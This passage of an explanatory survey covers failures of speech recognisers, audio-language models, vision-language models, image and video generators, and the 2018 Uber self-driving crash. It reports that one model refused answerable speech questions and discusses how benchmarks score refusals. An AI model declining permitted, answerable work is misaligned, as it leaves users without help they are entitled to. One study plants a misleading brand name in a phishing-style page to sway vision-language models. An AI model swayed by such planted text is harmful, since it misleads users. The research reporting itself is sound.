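| Retraining those heads (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Adjusting encoder features (Aparin and colleagues) | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% |
| Removing directions, always (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% |
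| Removing directions, gated (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |

The three teams used the same model and noise clips but reported different starting rates, mainly because they counted differently. Wang and colleagues counted any output, while the other two teams first applied versions of Whisper's no-speech filter. The final rates are therefore not directly comparable either.

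Each repair that changes the network reduces accuracy somewhat. Removing directions without gating discarded 10.5% of the audiobook clips as silence, compared with 2.86% for the gated version. Adjusting the encoder damaged Chinese recognition far more than English, raising the character error rate on one Chinese test from 9.29% to 59.92%. The autoencoder had probably not been trained on Chinese speech.

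Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also tested WhisperX, a version of Whisper with a separate voice detector. It invented text for 5.24% of clips on average across three noise collections, compared with 4.09% for their gated method. It discarded no audiobook clips and had a word error rate of 2.67%. These results suggest that a service that can run a separate detector has little reason to alter the decoder.

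### Why training on silence deletes speech

Wang and colleagues also retrained the whole decoder on noise. It then wrote text for only 0.01% of noise clips, but its word error rate on speech was 100%, the same as a program that never writes anything. When every training example has an empty transcript, a model can reach the lowest possible loss by stopping immediately on every recording. Retraining just three heads limited how far the model could move towards that solution.

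Mixing some ordinary speech into the training data helps, but may not be enough. A Malay version of Whisper's turbo model was trained on speech and noise. In Zolkepli's tests, it wrote words for 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 59.5% for the original. But it recovered only 41.1% of phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 68.0% for the original. Specialising in Malay probably caused part of this loss, since many of the phrases were in other languages.

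Zolkepli's remedy was to train on recordings of the phrases that recognisers tend to invent. He compiled 40,891 of these phrases in 100 languages, selected those that had appeared at least twice, and used speech synthesisers to produce 22,845 training clips. The model trained on both music clips with empty transcripts and clips in which a voice really says "thank you for watching", so it can get both right only by using the sound.

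To test the idea, he trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data included the spoken phrases. Including them reduced invented text on real recordings without voices in 31 pairs and improved recognition of the phrases in 32. But it also reduced the share of training clips with empty transcripts from 77% to 47%, so the experiment can't show whether the models needed these particular phrases or just more speech.

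The best model wrote words for only one of 42 silent clips (2.4%), down from 26 (61.9%). On 4,421 real recordings without voices, the rate fell from 99.9% to 47.8%. Zolkepli had found these recordings largely by searching for cases where Whisper large-v3 failed, which is why the original rate was so high. For the same reason, 47.8% isn't an estimate of the rate for ordinary background noise.

The same model recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%, but the test used synthetic voices like those it was trained on. Its word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

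### Unequal errors across speakers

Recognisers also make more ordinary mistakes for some speakers than for others. Koenecke and colleagues cite earlier evidence that commercial systems do worse on African American English. Only 27 of the 437 participants in their own study were African American, too few to show much about whether recognisers also invent more text for these speakers.

The differences between languages are even larger. Zolkepli measured Whisper large-v3's character error rate, which applies the same formula to characters instead of words, on 20 clips in each of 58 languages. The rate was about 1% for Spanish and 181% for Amharic. A recogniser can't substitute or delete more characters than the reference contains, so at least 81 percentage points of the Amharic error rate must come from extra characters.

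Speech disorders cause problems even for the newest systems. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 recognisers and audio-language models on speech from people with dysarthria, a motor disorder that makes speech hard to articulate. The best, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a word error rate of 13.4%, compared with 14.4% for Whisper large-v3. Errors rose sharply with severity, especially for people with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. The study capped each clip's error rate at 100%, so these averages understate the effect of long invented passages.

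Moure and colleagues then gave ten audio-language models information about the speaker, such as a diagnosis and a clinician's description of the voice. This rarely helped and often made the transcripts worse. In two models they examined more closely, a description of the wrong speaker did no more harm than the correct one, which suggests that the models were reacting to the extra text rather than its medical content.

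Training on dysarthric speech helped much more. It cut Voxtral-Small-24B's word error rate from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers who were not in its training data. A smaller model, Gemma-4-E2B, improved from 30.2% to 20.4%, which is still about one error for every five words. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from a shortage of such speech in training.

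## Ignored and conflicting inputs in audio and audio-visual models

Audio-language models give text answers to written questions about a recording, such as which instrument is playing, who spoke first or whether a dog barked. A model can give a plausible answer while making little use of the sound, because the wording of the question often suggests an answer and some models also receive a transcript or a video.

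### Three ways to get a recording wrong

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In perceptual hallucination, the model invents a sound, a speaker or an emotion, for example by counting a cat's meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell. In grounding and attribution failure, it detects something real but assigns it to the wrong moment, speaker or source, for example by reporting that a siren came before a bark when it came after. In modality neglect, it relies on text and largely ignores the sound. For example, it answers "five" when a speaker says "three cats" but a faulty transcript reads "five cats".

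A single wrong answer seldom shows which failure caused it. If a model is asked "How many times does the cat meow?" about a recording of a doorbell and answers "two", it may have mistaken the doorbell for a cat, or it may have assumed there was a cat because the question mentioned one.

*HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiled 5,720 questions about speech, everyday sounds and music, and tested nine to eleven models in each area. The best average scores were 52.8% for speech, 84.7% for everyday sounds and 75.8% for music. Some questions were about whether a recording contained a particular sound. Kimi-Audio answered 93.6% of these correctly when the sound was present, but only 6.4% when the question named a randomly chosen sound that was absent. A model would get about the same scores by answering "yes" 94% of the time regardless of the recording. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 88.0% and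 98.2% on the same two sets, so the questions are answerable.

Some of the music scores are hard to interpret because several models scored exactly 0% or 100% on questions about which of two musical sounds came first or was louder. A model that always gave the same answer, without using the recording, could get these scores if nearly all the questions had the same correct answer.

Accuracy scores also don't distinguish invented answers from refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8% on yes/no questions about whether two voices overlap, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Zhao and colleagues found that it refused to answer across most speech tasks, even though the recordings contained the answers.

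### Low hallucination rates and refusals to answer

*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) counts unsupported claims instead of wrong answers. It has 12,000 open-ended questions about 3,000 clips, divided equally among music, everyday sounds and speech. Half the questions contain a false premise about the recording, such as the cat in the doorbell clip. The other half ask for facts from outside the recording, such as which microphone recorded a breaking glass or what an invented reference book says about a drum. A language model checks each reply for unsupported claims. A reply that expresses uncertainty counts as supported.

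When people judged 1,000 answers to HalluAudio's questions, they found substantially fewer hallucinations than HalluAudio's own scoring did, which had counted some expressions of uncertainty and some incomplete but supported answers as hallucinations.

All ten models that Soi and colleagues tested hallucinated most about music and least about speech. Gemini 3.7 Flash made unsupported claims in 36.5% of its replies overall, with rates of 54.4% for music, 40.4% for everyday sounds and 14.7% for speech. When questions contained a false premise about the recording, its rate was 73.6% for music and 9.5% for speech. Soi and colleagues suggest that spoken words give a model explicit evidence against a false premise, while music and other sounds require more interpretation.

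These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the questions are designed to mislead. The judge also can't listen to the clips and relies on written descriptions, so it may mark a real sound as invented if the description omits it.

Qwen2.5-Omni, an older open model, had the lowest overall hallucination rate, 36.1%, partly because it often declined to answer. It declined about three-quarters of the questions that asked for outside facts about everyday sounds, and its hallucination rate on them was 15.2%. If every refusal counted as supported, about 61% of its other replies to these questions contained an unsupported claim (15.2 / 25).

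The table shows three imaginary models that each receive 100 answerable questions.

| Model | Declines | Unsupported answers | Supported answers | Hallucination rate | Unsupported share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 15 | 10 | 15% | 60% |
| B | 10 | 15 | 75 | 15% | 17% |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% | No answers |

A and B look equally good by hallucination rate alone, and C looks best even though it never answers anything. Reporting how often each model declines shows the difference between them. But declining is sometimes correct, because some questions can't be answered from the audio. For example, nobody can identify a microphone from the sound of breaking glass. Evaluators therefore also need to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

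### Text that overrides a picture

A model can also recognise what is in an input and still base its answer on something else. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) reported an early example in CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. CLIP recognised an apple, but classified it as an iPod after the researchers stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it. Reading words is a useful shortcut in CLIP's training, because pictures on the web often contain words that also appear in their captions.

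Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, studied text that comes alongside a picture. They gave ten vision-language models 5,500 questions about images, each with an accurate description, a misleading one or an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The prompt warned that the text might be wrong. They then looked at the questions where a model gave one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone, and calculated

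text preference = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

When ordinary photographs were paired with misleading descriptions, text preference was 9.6% for Claude Sonnet, 27.1% for GPT-4o, 82.7% for Claude Haiku and 85.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The misleading text cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 79.5% to 28.7%.

Like shape bias, this ratio leaves out answers that match neither cue, so it needs to be read together with accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B had a text preference of 29.2%, close to GPT-4o's, but its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 50.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 78.4% to 70.8%.

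Following the text can be reasonable when a picture is hard to interpret. GPT-4o's text preference rose to 49.0% on mathematical figures, where it answered only 58.9% of questions correctly from the image. Following the text is riskier when someone else controls it. Deng and colleagues asked models to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's code, then put a misleading brand name in the code, as a phishing site might. The accuracy of Molmo-7B-D, an open model, fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet were unaffected. All these models are now old, and the large differences among them suggest that combining images with text does not inherently cause the problem.

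### Separating neglect from conflict

If a video shows a dog while the soundtrack contains only a siren, a model may report barking because it can't recognise a siren, because it ignores the soundtrack whenever it has a picture (neglect), or because it uses both inputs but favours the picture when they conflict. To tell these apart, a researcher can ask the model what the sound is under four conditions: sound alone, picture alone, matching sound and picture, and conflicting sound and picture.

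| Pattern of results | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Mostly wrong with sound alone, mostly right when both agree | The model can't recognise the sound and infers it from the picture |
| Mostly right with sound alone; when the inputs disagree, the same answers as with the picture alone | Neglect: the sound has no effect once there is a picture |
| Mostly right with sound alone; when the inputs disagree, some answers match the sound and others the picture | Conflict: both inputs affect the answer |
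| Mostly right with sound alone; when the inputs disagree, many answers match neither | The mismatch disrupts the model without favouring either input |
| Mostly right with sound alone and when the inputs disagree | The model relies on the sound, as the question requires |

For example, a model might name the sound of the pictured object in 90 of 100 silent videos. If it still does so in 90 when the soundtrack contains a different sound, the soundtrack has made no difference. If that number falls to 60 and the model names the real sound in 35 cases, it is using both the soundtrack and the picture. Tests where the sound matches the picture can't distinguish these two cases, because both inputs lead to the same answer.

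In *DEAF* (2026), GPT-4o-Audio named a speaker's emotion correctly 93.6% of the time when the prompt stated it, but at most 2.9% of the time when the prompt contradicted the voice. *DEAF* attributes such failures to models recognising the acoustic evidence but not acting on it. However, a model that copied the emotion from the prompt would produce much the same figures, so a test with sound alone is needed to show whether the model can recognise emotion from the voice.

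Billa (2026) ran all four conditions with speech and text in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*. The test pairs recordings in eight languages with transcripts that have one altered detail, such as a number, creating 57,602 conflicts. The model is told that the transcript may be wrong and asked to answer from the recording. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 97.2% of questions correctly from sound alone but followed the wrong transcript in 16.6% of conflicts, so poor recognition can't be the main cause.

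In a control, Billa replaced each recording with Whisper's transcript of it, so the model had to choose between two texts. Gemini then followed the wrong text 1.6% of the time, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 23.2% to 0.9%. Both models could follow the instruction about which source to trust, but did so much less reliably when that source was a recording.

Weak recognition matters more for Qwen2-Audio, which followed the wrong transcript in 63.2% of conflicts and scored 77.9% from sound alone. Each question has two options, so a model would score 77.9% if it recognized the relevant detail in 56% of questions and guessed on the rest. Even if it followed the transcript in all of the remaining 44%, weak recognition would not explain the full 63.2%.

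The wording of the prompt had a large effect. In English and Japanese, Gemini followed the wrong transcript 19.0% of the time with the usual warning and 3.8% when the prompt said someone had deliberately corrupted the transcript. Requiring the model to transcribe the recording before answering raised the rate to 33%. The rate also depended on the language, at 8.1% in English and 31.8% in Chinese. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) adds another control by presenting the sound and text in both orders, since a model may favour whichever comes first or last.

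Text overrides cues in the voice more easily than it overrides spoken words. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tested conflicts between text and voice over emotion, sarcasm and the speaker's identity, and six models followed the text in 78% of these conflicts on average.

### Sounds guessed from the picture

With video, the misleading input is often the picture rather than text. *MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a video in which a man stands in front of a boat. A model reported the occasional splash of a fish jumping out of the water, although the soundtrack contained no splash. It also wrongly described the man as demonstrating a fish finder.

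*AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) tests for such errors. It asks whether a visible object is making a sound, and half the time the object is silent. The best of six models was right 61.3% of the time. Video-LLaMA answered "yes" every time and scored 50.2%. The test also covers the reverse error, in which a model reports something as visible when it is only audible. On those questions, OneLLM scored 53.7% with sound and video but 76.5% with video alone. Its developers had not trained it on sound and video together, which may explain why adding sound lowered its score so much.

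Models have improved since then. In tests by Chung and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 73.0% on questions about silent objects and 80.7% on questions testing the reverse error. Newer benchmarks use subtler mismatches. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) mutes one of several visible instruments in a performance and asks whether it can be heard. *SVHalluc* (2026) tests whether models connect what people say with what the video shows. Open models often did little better than guessing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better.

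Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, used a design close to the four conditions above. They collected 658 videos with a visible sound source, then made a second version of each with a different soundtrack. When they silenced the original videos, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite still named the missing sound correctly 59.2% of the time. This result resembles that of the Mirage study, in which models answered questions about missing images, but here the picture gave a strong clue to the sound.

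When the soundtrack came from another video, Gemini's accuracy on sound fell to a few per cent while its accuracy on the picture barely changed, which suggests neglect of the audio. However, most models in the study also did much worse on sound when the screen was black, so weak recognition may have contributed. Mismatched soundtracks reduced Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on both sound and picture, but it still answered many questions correctly, which suggests conflict between the two inputs.

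Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, looked for the cause inside a smaller version of Qwen2.5-Omni. They asked it to describe 500 videos, half of them with swapped soundtracks, and had a language model score the descriptions. The descriptions scored 60% for sound on matching videos and 23% on mismatched ones. But when the researchers converted the model's internal representation of the sound into words, those words scored 61.4%. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the description scores, because the internal words only had to mention a sound, while a description had to state it as part of the scene.

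Their stronger evidence comes from blocking parts of the network. When they prevented the words of the answer from drawing on the picture in the deeper layers, descriptions of mismatched sounds improved, so the picture had been suppressing information that the model had. When they blocked the sound in ordinary videos, descriptions of the sound did not get worse, which suggests that the model had been inferring much of it from the picture.

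### Making models use the sound

One remedy needs no retraining. At each step, a program calculates the score of every possible next word twice, with and without the sound, and combines the results:

new score = 2 × score with sound − score without sound

If "barking" scores 5 both with and without the sound, its new score is 5. If "siren" scores 4 with the sound and 1 without it, its new score is 7, so it ranks above "barking". Soi and colleagues tested this method, called audio-aware decoding, on eight models. It reduced Kimi-Audio's overall hallucination rate from 50.5% to 32.8%, but Qwen2.5-Omni's only from 36.1% to 35.9%. On questions with a false premise about the recording, Qwen2.5-Omni's rate fell from 37.2% to 25.2% for speech but rose from 50.6% to 64.4% for everyday sounds.

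For video, the program also has to determine which input matters. Chung and colleagues' method first asks the model whether a question needs sound, video or both, and uses the probabilities of those three answers to set the strength of each comparison. It raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on AVHBench from 76.9% to 81.6%. The program must calculate scores for four combinations of intact and altered inputs at every step, which adds considerably to the computation.

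Models probably learn to neglect the soundtrack partly because ordinary videos usually show what is making the sound. Retraining addresses this. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) describes training with swapped soundtracks, which penalises a model for giving the same description of a video when its sound has changed. In an earlier experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Video-LLaMA to connect sounds with language and to answer questions like those in AVHBench. Its accuracy on silent objects rose from 50.2% to 77.3%. The same automated process produced the training and test questions, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format.

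## Errors of image and video generators

Image and video generators can also neglect part of their input, which is usually a written prompt. Other errors have little to do with the prompt. For example, a generator may produce a hand with six fingers, or a lifelike video in which two balls dropped together from the same height land at different times.

### Wrong counts, positions and colours

In a composition error, a generator draws each object well but combines them wrongly. Given the prompt "a red cup to the left of two green books", for example, it may draw three books, put the cup on the right, or make the cup green.

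GenEval, a test from 2023, measures such errors with short prompts. *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) explains that an object detector checks whether each picture contains the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. Scores have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90 since then. Generators have become much better at positioning objects. On this task, *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports 0.22 for the older FLUX.1 Dev and 0.85 for its own model. Matching colours to the right objects remains harder, with scores of 0.71 for the paper's model and 0.77 for Qwen-Image.

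Vatsa, Bharati and Singh argue in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* that attention, which blends information by continuous weights, is fundamentally unsuited to discrete logic such as counting. Newer generators also use attention but have improved at positioning objects, so this seems unlikely to be a fixed limit. Training captions may explain more of the errors than attention does. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) examined a large web collection and found that some spatial phrases are far more frequent in its captions than others.

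### Scoring a picture automatically

CLIPScore, an early measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two, so like CLIP, it has trouble telling left from right. *TIFA* (2023) turns the prompt into questions, such as "Is the cup red?", and has a vision-language model answer them. A later version, Soft-TIFA, averages the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct answers. If these are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.65. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.36, which better reflects that the picture does not match the prompt.

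The judge can also be wrong, especially about counts. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) warn of benchmark drift, in which a fixed judge becomes less reliable as generators improve. Their replacement for GenEval has 800 prompts with three to ten elements each.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) divides the judge's work into smaller steps. To grade a picture of 23 dice that should sum to 131, software draws a box around each die, a vision-language model checks the boxes, and an ordinary program counts the dice and adds their values. If the boxes still aren't right after several attempts, the task doesn't count towards the score. This may inflate some generators' scores, because illegible text and unexpected objects are among the reasons the boxes fail.

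### The best generators in 2026

GenOlympiad has 801 prompts chosen to be as hard as possible. The table shows the percentage of graded tasks in which a picture met every requirement. "Hidden calculation" covers prompts like the one about dice, where the generator has to calculate something that isn't given in the prompt.

| System | All tasks | Quantity and precision | Space and 3D | Hidden calculation |
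|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 38.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 24.3 | 12.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 58.4 |

Rewriting the prompts helped most with hidden calculation, presumably because the language model did the arithmetic first, but it didn't help with space and 3D. So some of these failures occur in working out what to draw, and others in the drawing itself. GPT-6 Astra avoids some of the drawing errors by writing a program that places each object exactly, but its pictures are less attractive.

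Combining requirements also lowers scores sharply. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested four generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Gemini 3 Pro Image, on scenes of simple coloured shapes, which people then annotated. The best generator's accuracy fell from 84% on prompts with one constraint to 20% on prompts with several. If each constraint independently had an 84% chance of success, six would all succeed 35% of the time (0.84⁶). The measured 20% is lower, which suggests that constraints interfere with one another, although the test has only 25 satisfiable prompts with three constraints and 25 with six.

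### A desk without a lamp

An image generator prompted for "a desk without a lamp" may well include a lamp. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, paired such prompts with positive versions. Depending on the generator, the unwanted concept appeared under both prompts in 8–19% of cases, and the negation only partly suppressed it in another 9–25%. They found essentially no cases of inversion, where the concept appears only when the prompt excludes it. In most of the remaining cases, the concept was too faint to label.

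*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open generator configurations on prompts such as "a non-red cup", and required the cup to be present. Average accuracy on colour was 85.0% for positive prompts and 31.3% for negated ones. The test uses ten colours, so choosing one at random would avoid red 90% of the time. Mentioning red apparently makes a red cup much more likely, even after "non-". Negation barely changed accuracy on whether objects were near each other, which was 45.8% for positive prompts and 43.2% for negated ones.

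Vision-language judges have a related weakness. They agreed with people less when Elfatairy and colleagues asked "Is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "Is the bench wooden?"

Captions usually describe what a picture contains, and Vatsa and colleagues report that training data contain almost no explicit negations. Improving the text encoder may not be enough to make generators follow negations. When Elfatairy and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an encoder trained to handle negation, its overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) reports better results from editing the prompt's vectors, and notes that earlier methods of suppressing unwanted objects often reduced image quality.

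### Samples that fall between clusters

Extra fingers need a different explanation, since a prompt may not mention hands. Aithal, Maini and colleagues proposed one in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) and demonstrated it on single numbers instead of pictures. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three tight clusters, or modes, centred on 1, 2 and 3. Each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.05, so 1.5 lies ten standard deviations from the nearest centre and practically never occurs in the training data. Yet some of the 100 million numbers the model generated fell between the clusters.

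To remove noise, a diffusion model relies on the score function, the slope of the logarithm of the probability density p:

s(x) = d/dx log p(x)

Changing the sign and scale of the network's noise prediction gives this slope. A positive score pushes a number up and a negative one pushes it down. Around a single cluster with centre μ and standard deviation σ, the score is s(x) = (μ − x)/σ², which pushes towards the centre. Between the clusters at 1 and 2, the true score jumps from about −190 at 1.49 to about +190 at 1.51, so a number just below the midpoint moves to the lower cluster and one just above it moves to the upper cluster.

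The network learns a smoother curve instead of this jump. Near the midpoint, the learned push is too weak, so a number still there in the last steps may never reach either cluster. Aithal and colleagues call this error "mode interpolation". When they replaced the learned score with the true one, no numbers fell in the gaps, which is strong evidence that smoothing caused the error in this example. The error also became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps or a wider gap.

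The evidence for pictures is less direct. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on images with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and about 5% of its outputs repeated a shape. Blending the pixels of two training images would give faint, overlapping shapes, not two sharp squares, so they suggest that the interpolation occurs in the network's internal representation. In a two-dimensional map of that representation, images with two squares appeared between two groups of ordinary images, but such maps can distort distances.

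They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and some of the hands it generated had six to eight fingers. This result fits the theory, but nobody knows the true score function for photographs, so they couldn't repeat the decisive check.

The theory led to a way of detecting errors. During generation, the model's prediction of the finished image keeps changing for faulty samples but settles for good ones. A filter based on this variation removed 80% of the faulty hands and kept 81% of the good ones. In the labelled set of 88 good and 40 faulty hands, that would reduce the faulty share from 31% to about 10% but also discard 17 good images.

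### Videos that break physical laws

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a video generator can learn physical laws from videos. They trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated balls that moved steadily, collided or fell, then gave the models the first three frames of new videos to continue. For steady motion within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, the largest model's average error in speed was 0.012, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither a hundred times more videos nor a larger model reliably reduced it.

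The errors suggest that the models copied similar training examples. One model was trained only on videos of fast balls, moving in both directions. When the first frames showed a slow ball rolling right, the model sometimes made the ball turn round, as if continuing a video of a ball rolling left. In another test, the training videos contained only slow and fast balls, and the model tended to speed up or slow down a ball of intermediate speed to match one of these groups. When the team narrowed the gap between the groups, the model usually kept the right speed. This error is the reverse of the one in the three-cluster example, where the wrong outputs fell in the gaps between clusters.

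Colour mattered more than shape when the models matched a new case to old ones. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests.

More varied training data helped with new combinations of familiar objects. When the number of combinations in the training data rose from 6 to 60, the share of generated videos that were physically implausible fell from 67% to 10%. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

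These were small models trained on simple shapes, and commercial generators may work differently. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that the internal states of video diffusion models reveal whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the videos they generate break physical laws. Similarly, some vision-language models encode one colour internally but name another.

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, tested six current video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Gemini Omni. Each received a text prompt and the first frame of a real experiment with two objects. For example, two blocks of different mass should slide down identical ramps in the same time. Comparing two objects avoids having to know the scale or frame rate of the video. If F₁ and F₂ are two quantities that should be equal, the score is

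S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

Blocks that take 2 and 3 seconds score 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The best generator, Wan2.2-14B, averaged 0.42 over eight phenomena, with Gemini Omni at 0.41 and Veo 3.1 at 0.38. All six generators scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality.

Two of the phenomena in the averages are scored differently, by the share of scenes in which two distances come out in the right order. For collisions, no generator scored above 7.4%, although random distances would be in the right order half the time. Scores this low may have a cause other than poor physics, such as blocks that never move. On the six phenomena scored with the formula, the three best generators average between 0.46 and 0.52, which is still poor.

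Average scores for physical consistency rose with model size in both families that Thozhiyoor and colleagues compared, from 0.21 to 0.42 for Wan2.2 and from 0.15 to 0.20 for Cosmos 2.5, although scores for some phenomena fell. The researchers nevertheless state that larger models are no more consistent with physics.

Human viewers in *Physion-Eval* (2026) found at least one physical error in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person videos from five leading generators. Automatic detection is less reliable. In the *Principia* study, the best of four vision-language models distinguished videos that obey physical laws from videos that break them about two-thirds of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

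### The same concepts in questions and prompts

Vision-language models and image generators both have trouble with counts and positions. *AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by turning the 300 MMVP questions into prompts. For a question about which way a dog is facing, the prompt might be "dog in grass looking to the right". Eleven vision-language models answered the questions, three generators drew the prompts, and people graded the pictures. As in MMVP, a model had to get both members of a pair right to score, and *AMVICC* counted a pair score below 70% as a failure. The table shows how many models failed on each of nine concepts.

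| Concept | Vision-language models failing (of 11) | Image generators failing (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 10 | 3 |
| Position | 10 | 2 |
| Orientation | 8 | 2 |
| State or condition | 8 | 2 |
| Viewpoint | 7 | 2 |
| Physical structure | 6 | 1 |
| Text | 3 | 3 |
| Colour and appearance | 2 | 1 |
| Presence of a feature | 0 | 2 |

Counting was the most widely shared failure, followed by position. Text was mainly a problem for generators. The presence or absence of a feature was too, partly because generators often couldn't leave something out. For example, none of the three generators produced a keyboard with the Z key hidden.

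The cut-off makes some differences look firmer than they are. The best generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, failed only on text (4 of 7 pairs correct) and count (8 of 12), and would have passed both with one more correct pair in each. The other two generators, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, are older, and newer systems may fail in different ways.

### Shared failures and shared causes

Vision-language models and generators both learn from captions that often leave out counts and directions, so the captions could be a common cause. But the same failure can also arise in different ways. A vision-language model may miscount even when its visual input contains the right number, whereas a generator is given the number in the prompt and has to produce that many separate objects.

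The nine concepts provide little evidence of a common cause. Across them, the average pair scores of the two kinds of model have a correlation of about 0.34, which could easily be chance with so few points. The comparison is also uneven, because Tong and colleagues chose the MMVP pictures to confuse CLIP. This made the questions harder for vision-language models built on similar encoders, but did not necessarily make the pictures harder to draw.

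A more direct test would be to train both kinds of model on the same pictures, once with ordinary captions and once with captions that state counts and positions. If the fuller captions improved both counting and drawing, missing information in captions would be a shared cause of both models' errors. If they helped only one kind of model, the other's errors would need a separate explanation.

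## Accidents and false alarms in deployed systems

Errors in a deployed system can cause harm, unlike errors on a benchmark, because a car or a police officer may act on them. How much harm they cause depends heavily on how designers and operators have planned for mistakes. The best-documented accidents and false alarms usually involve two errors, one in recognising the scene and another in the decisions that followed.

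### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

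The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
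| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a goal typical of its class. It generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. If an object moves sideways by 0.7 metres every half-second, a program can use three positions to calculate a speed of 1.4 metres per second and predict that the object will cross a 3.5-metre lane in 2.5 seconds. The program can't calculate a speed from the latest position alone.

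A stable but wrong label might not have been enough. When the software briefly kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle", it predicted that the object would travel along the next lane, not across it. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian.

At 3.9 seconds before the crash, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact and travelling at 45 mph. By a rough calculation, it could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's limits on how hard the system could brake and how quickly braking could build up. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the crash, only about 22 metres remained.

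The software then held back braking for one second, a step Uber called action suppression. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make its cars brake violently for no reason. It gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began, and she had been looking down towards her phone. After the second had passed, the software calculated that the braking it was allowed to use couldn't prevent a collision. Uber had designed it to respond in that situation by sounding an alert and slowing gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

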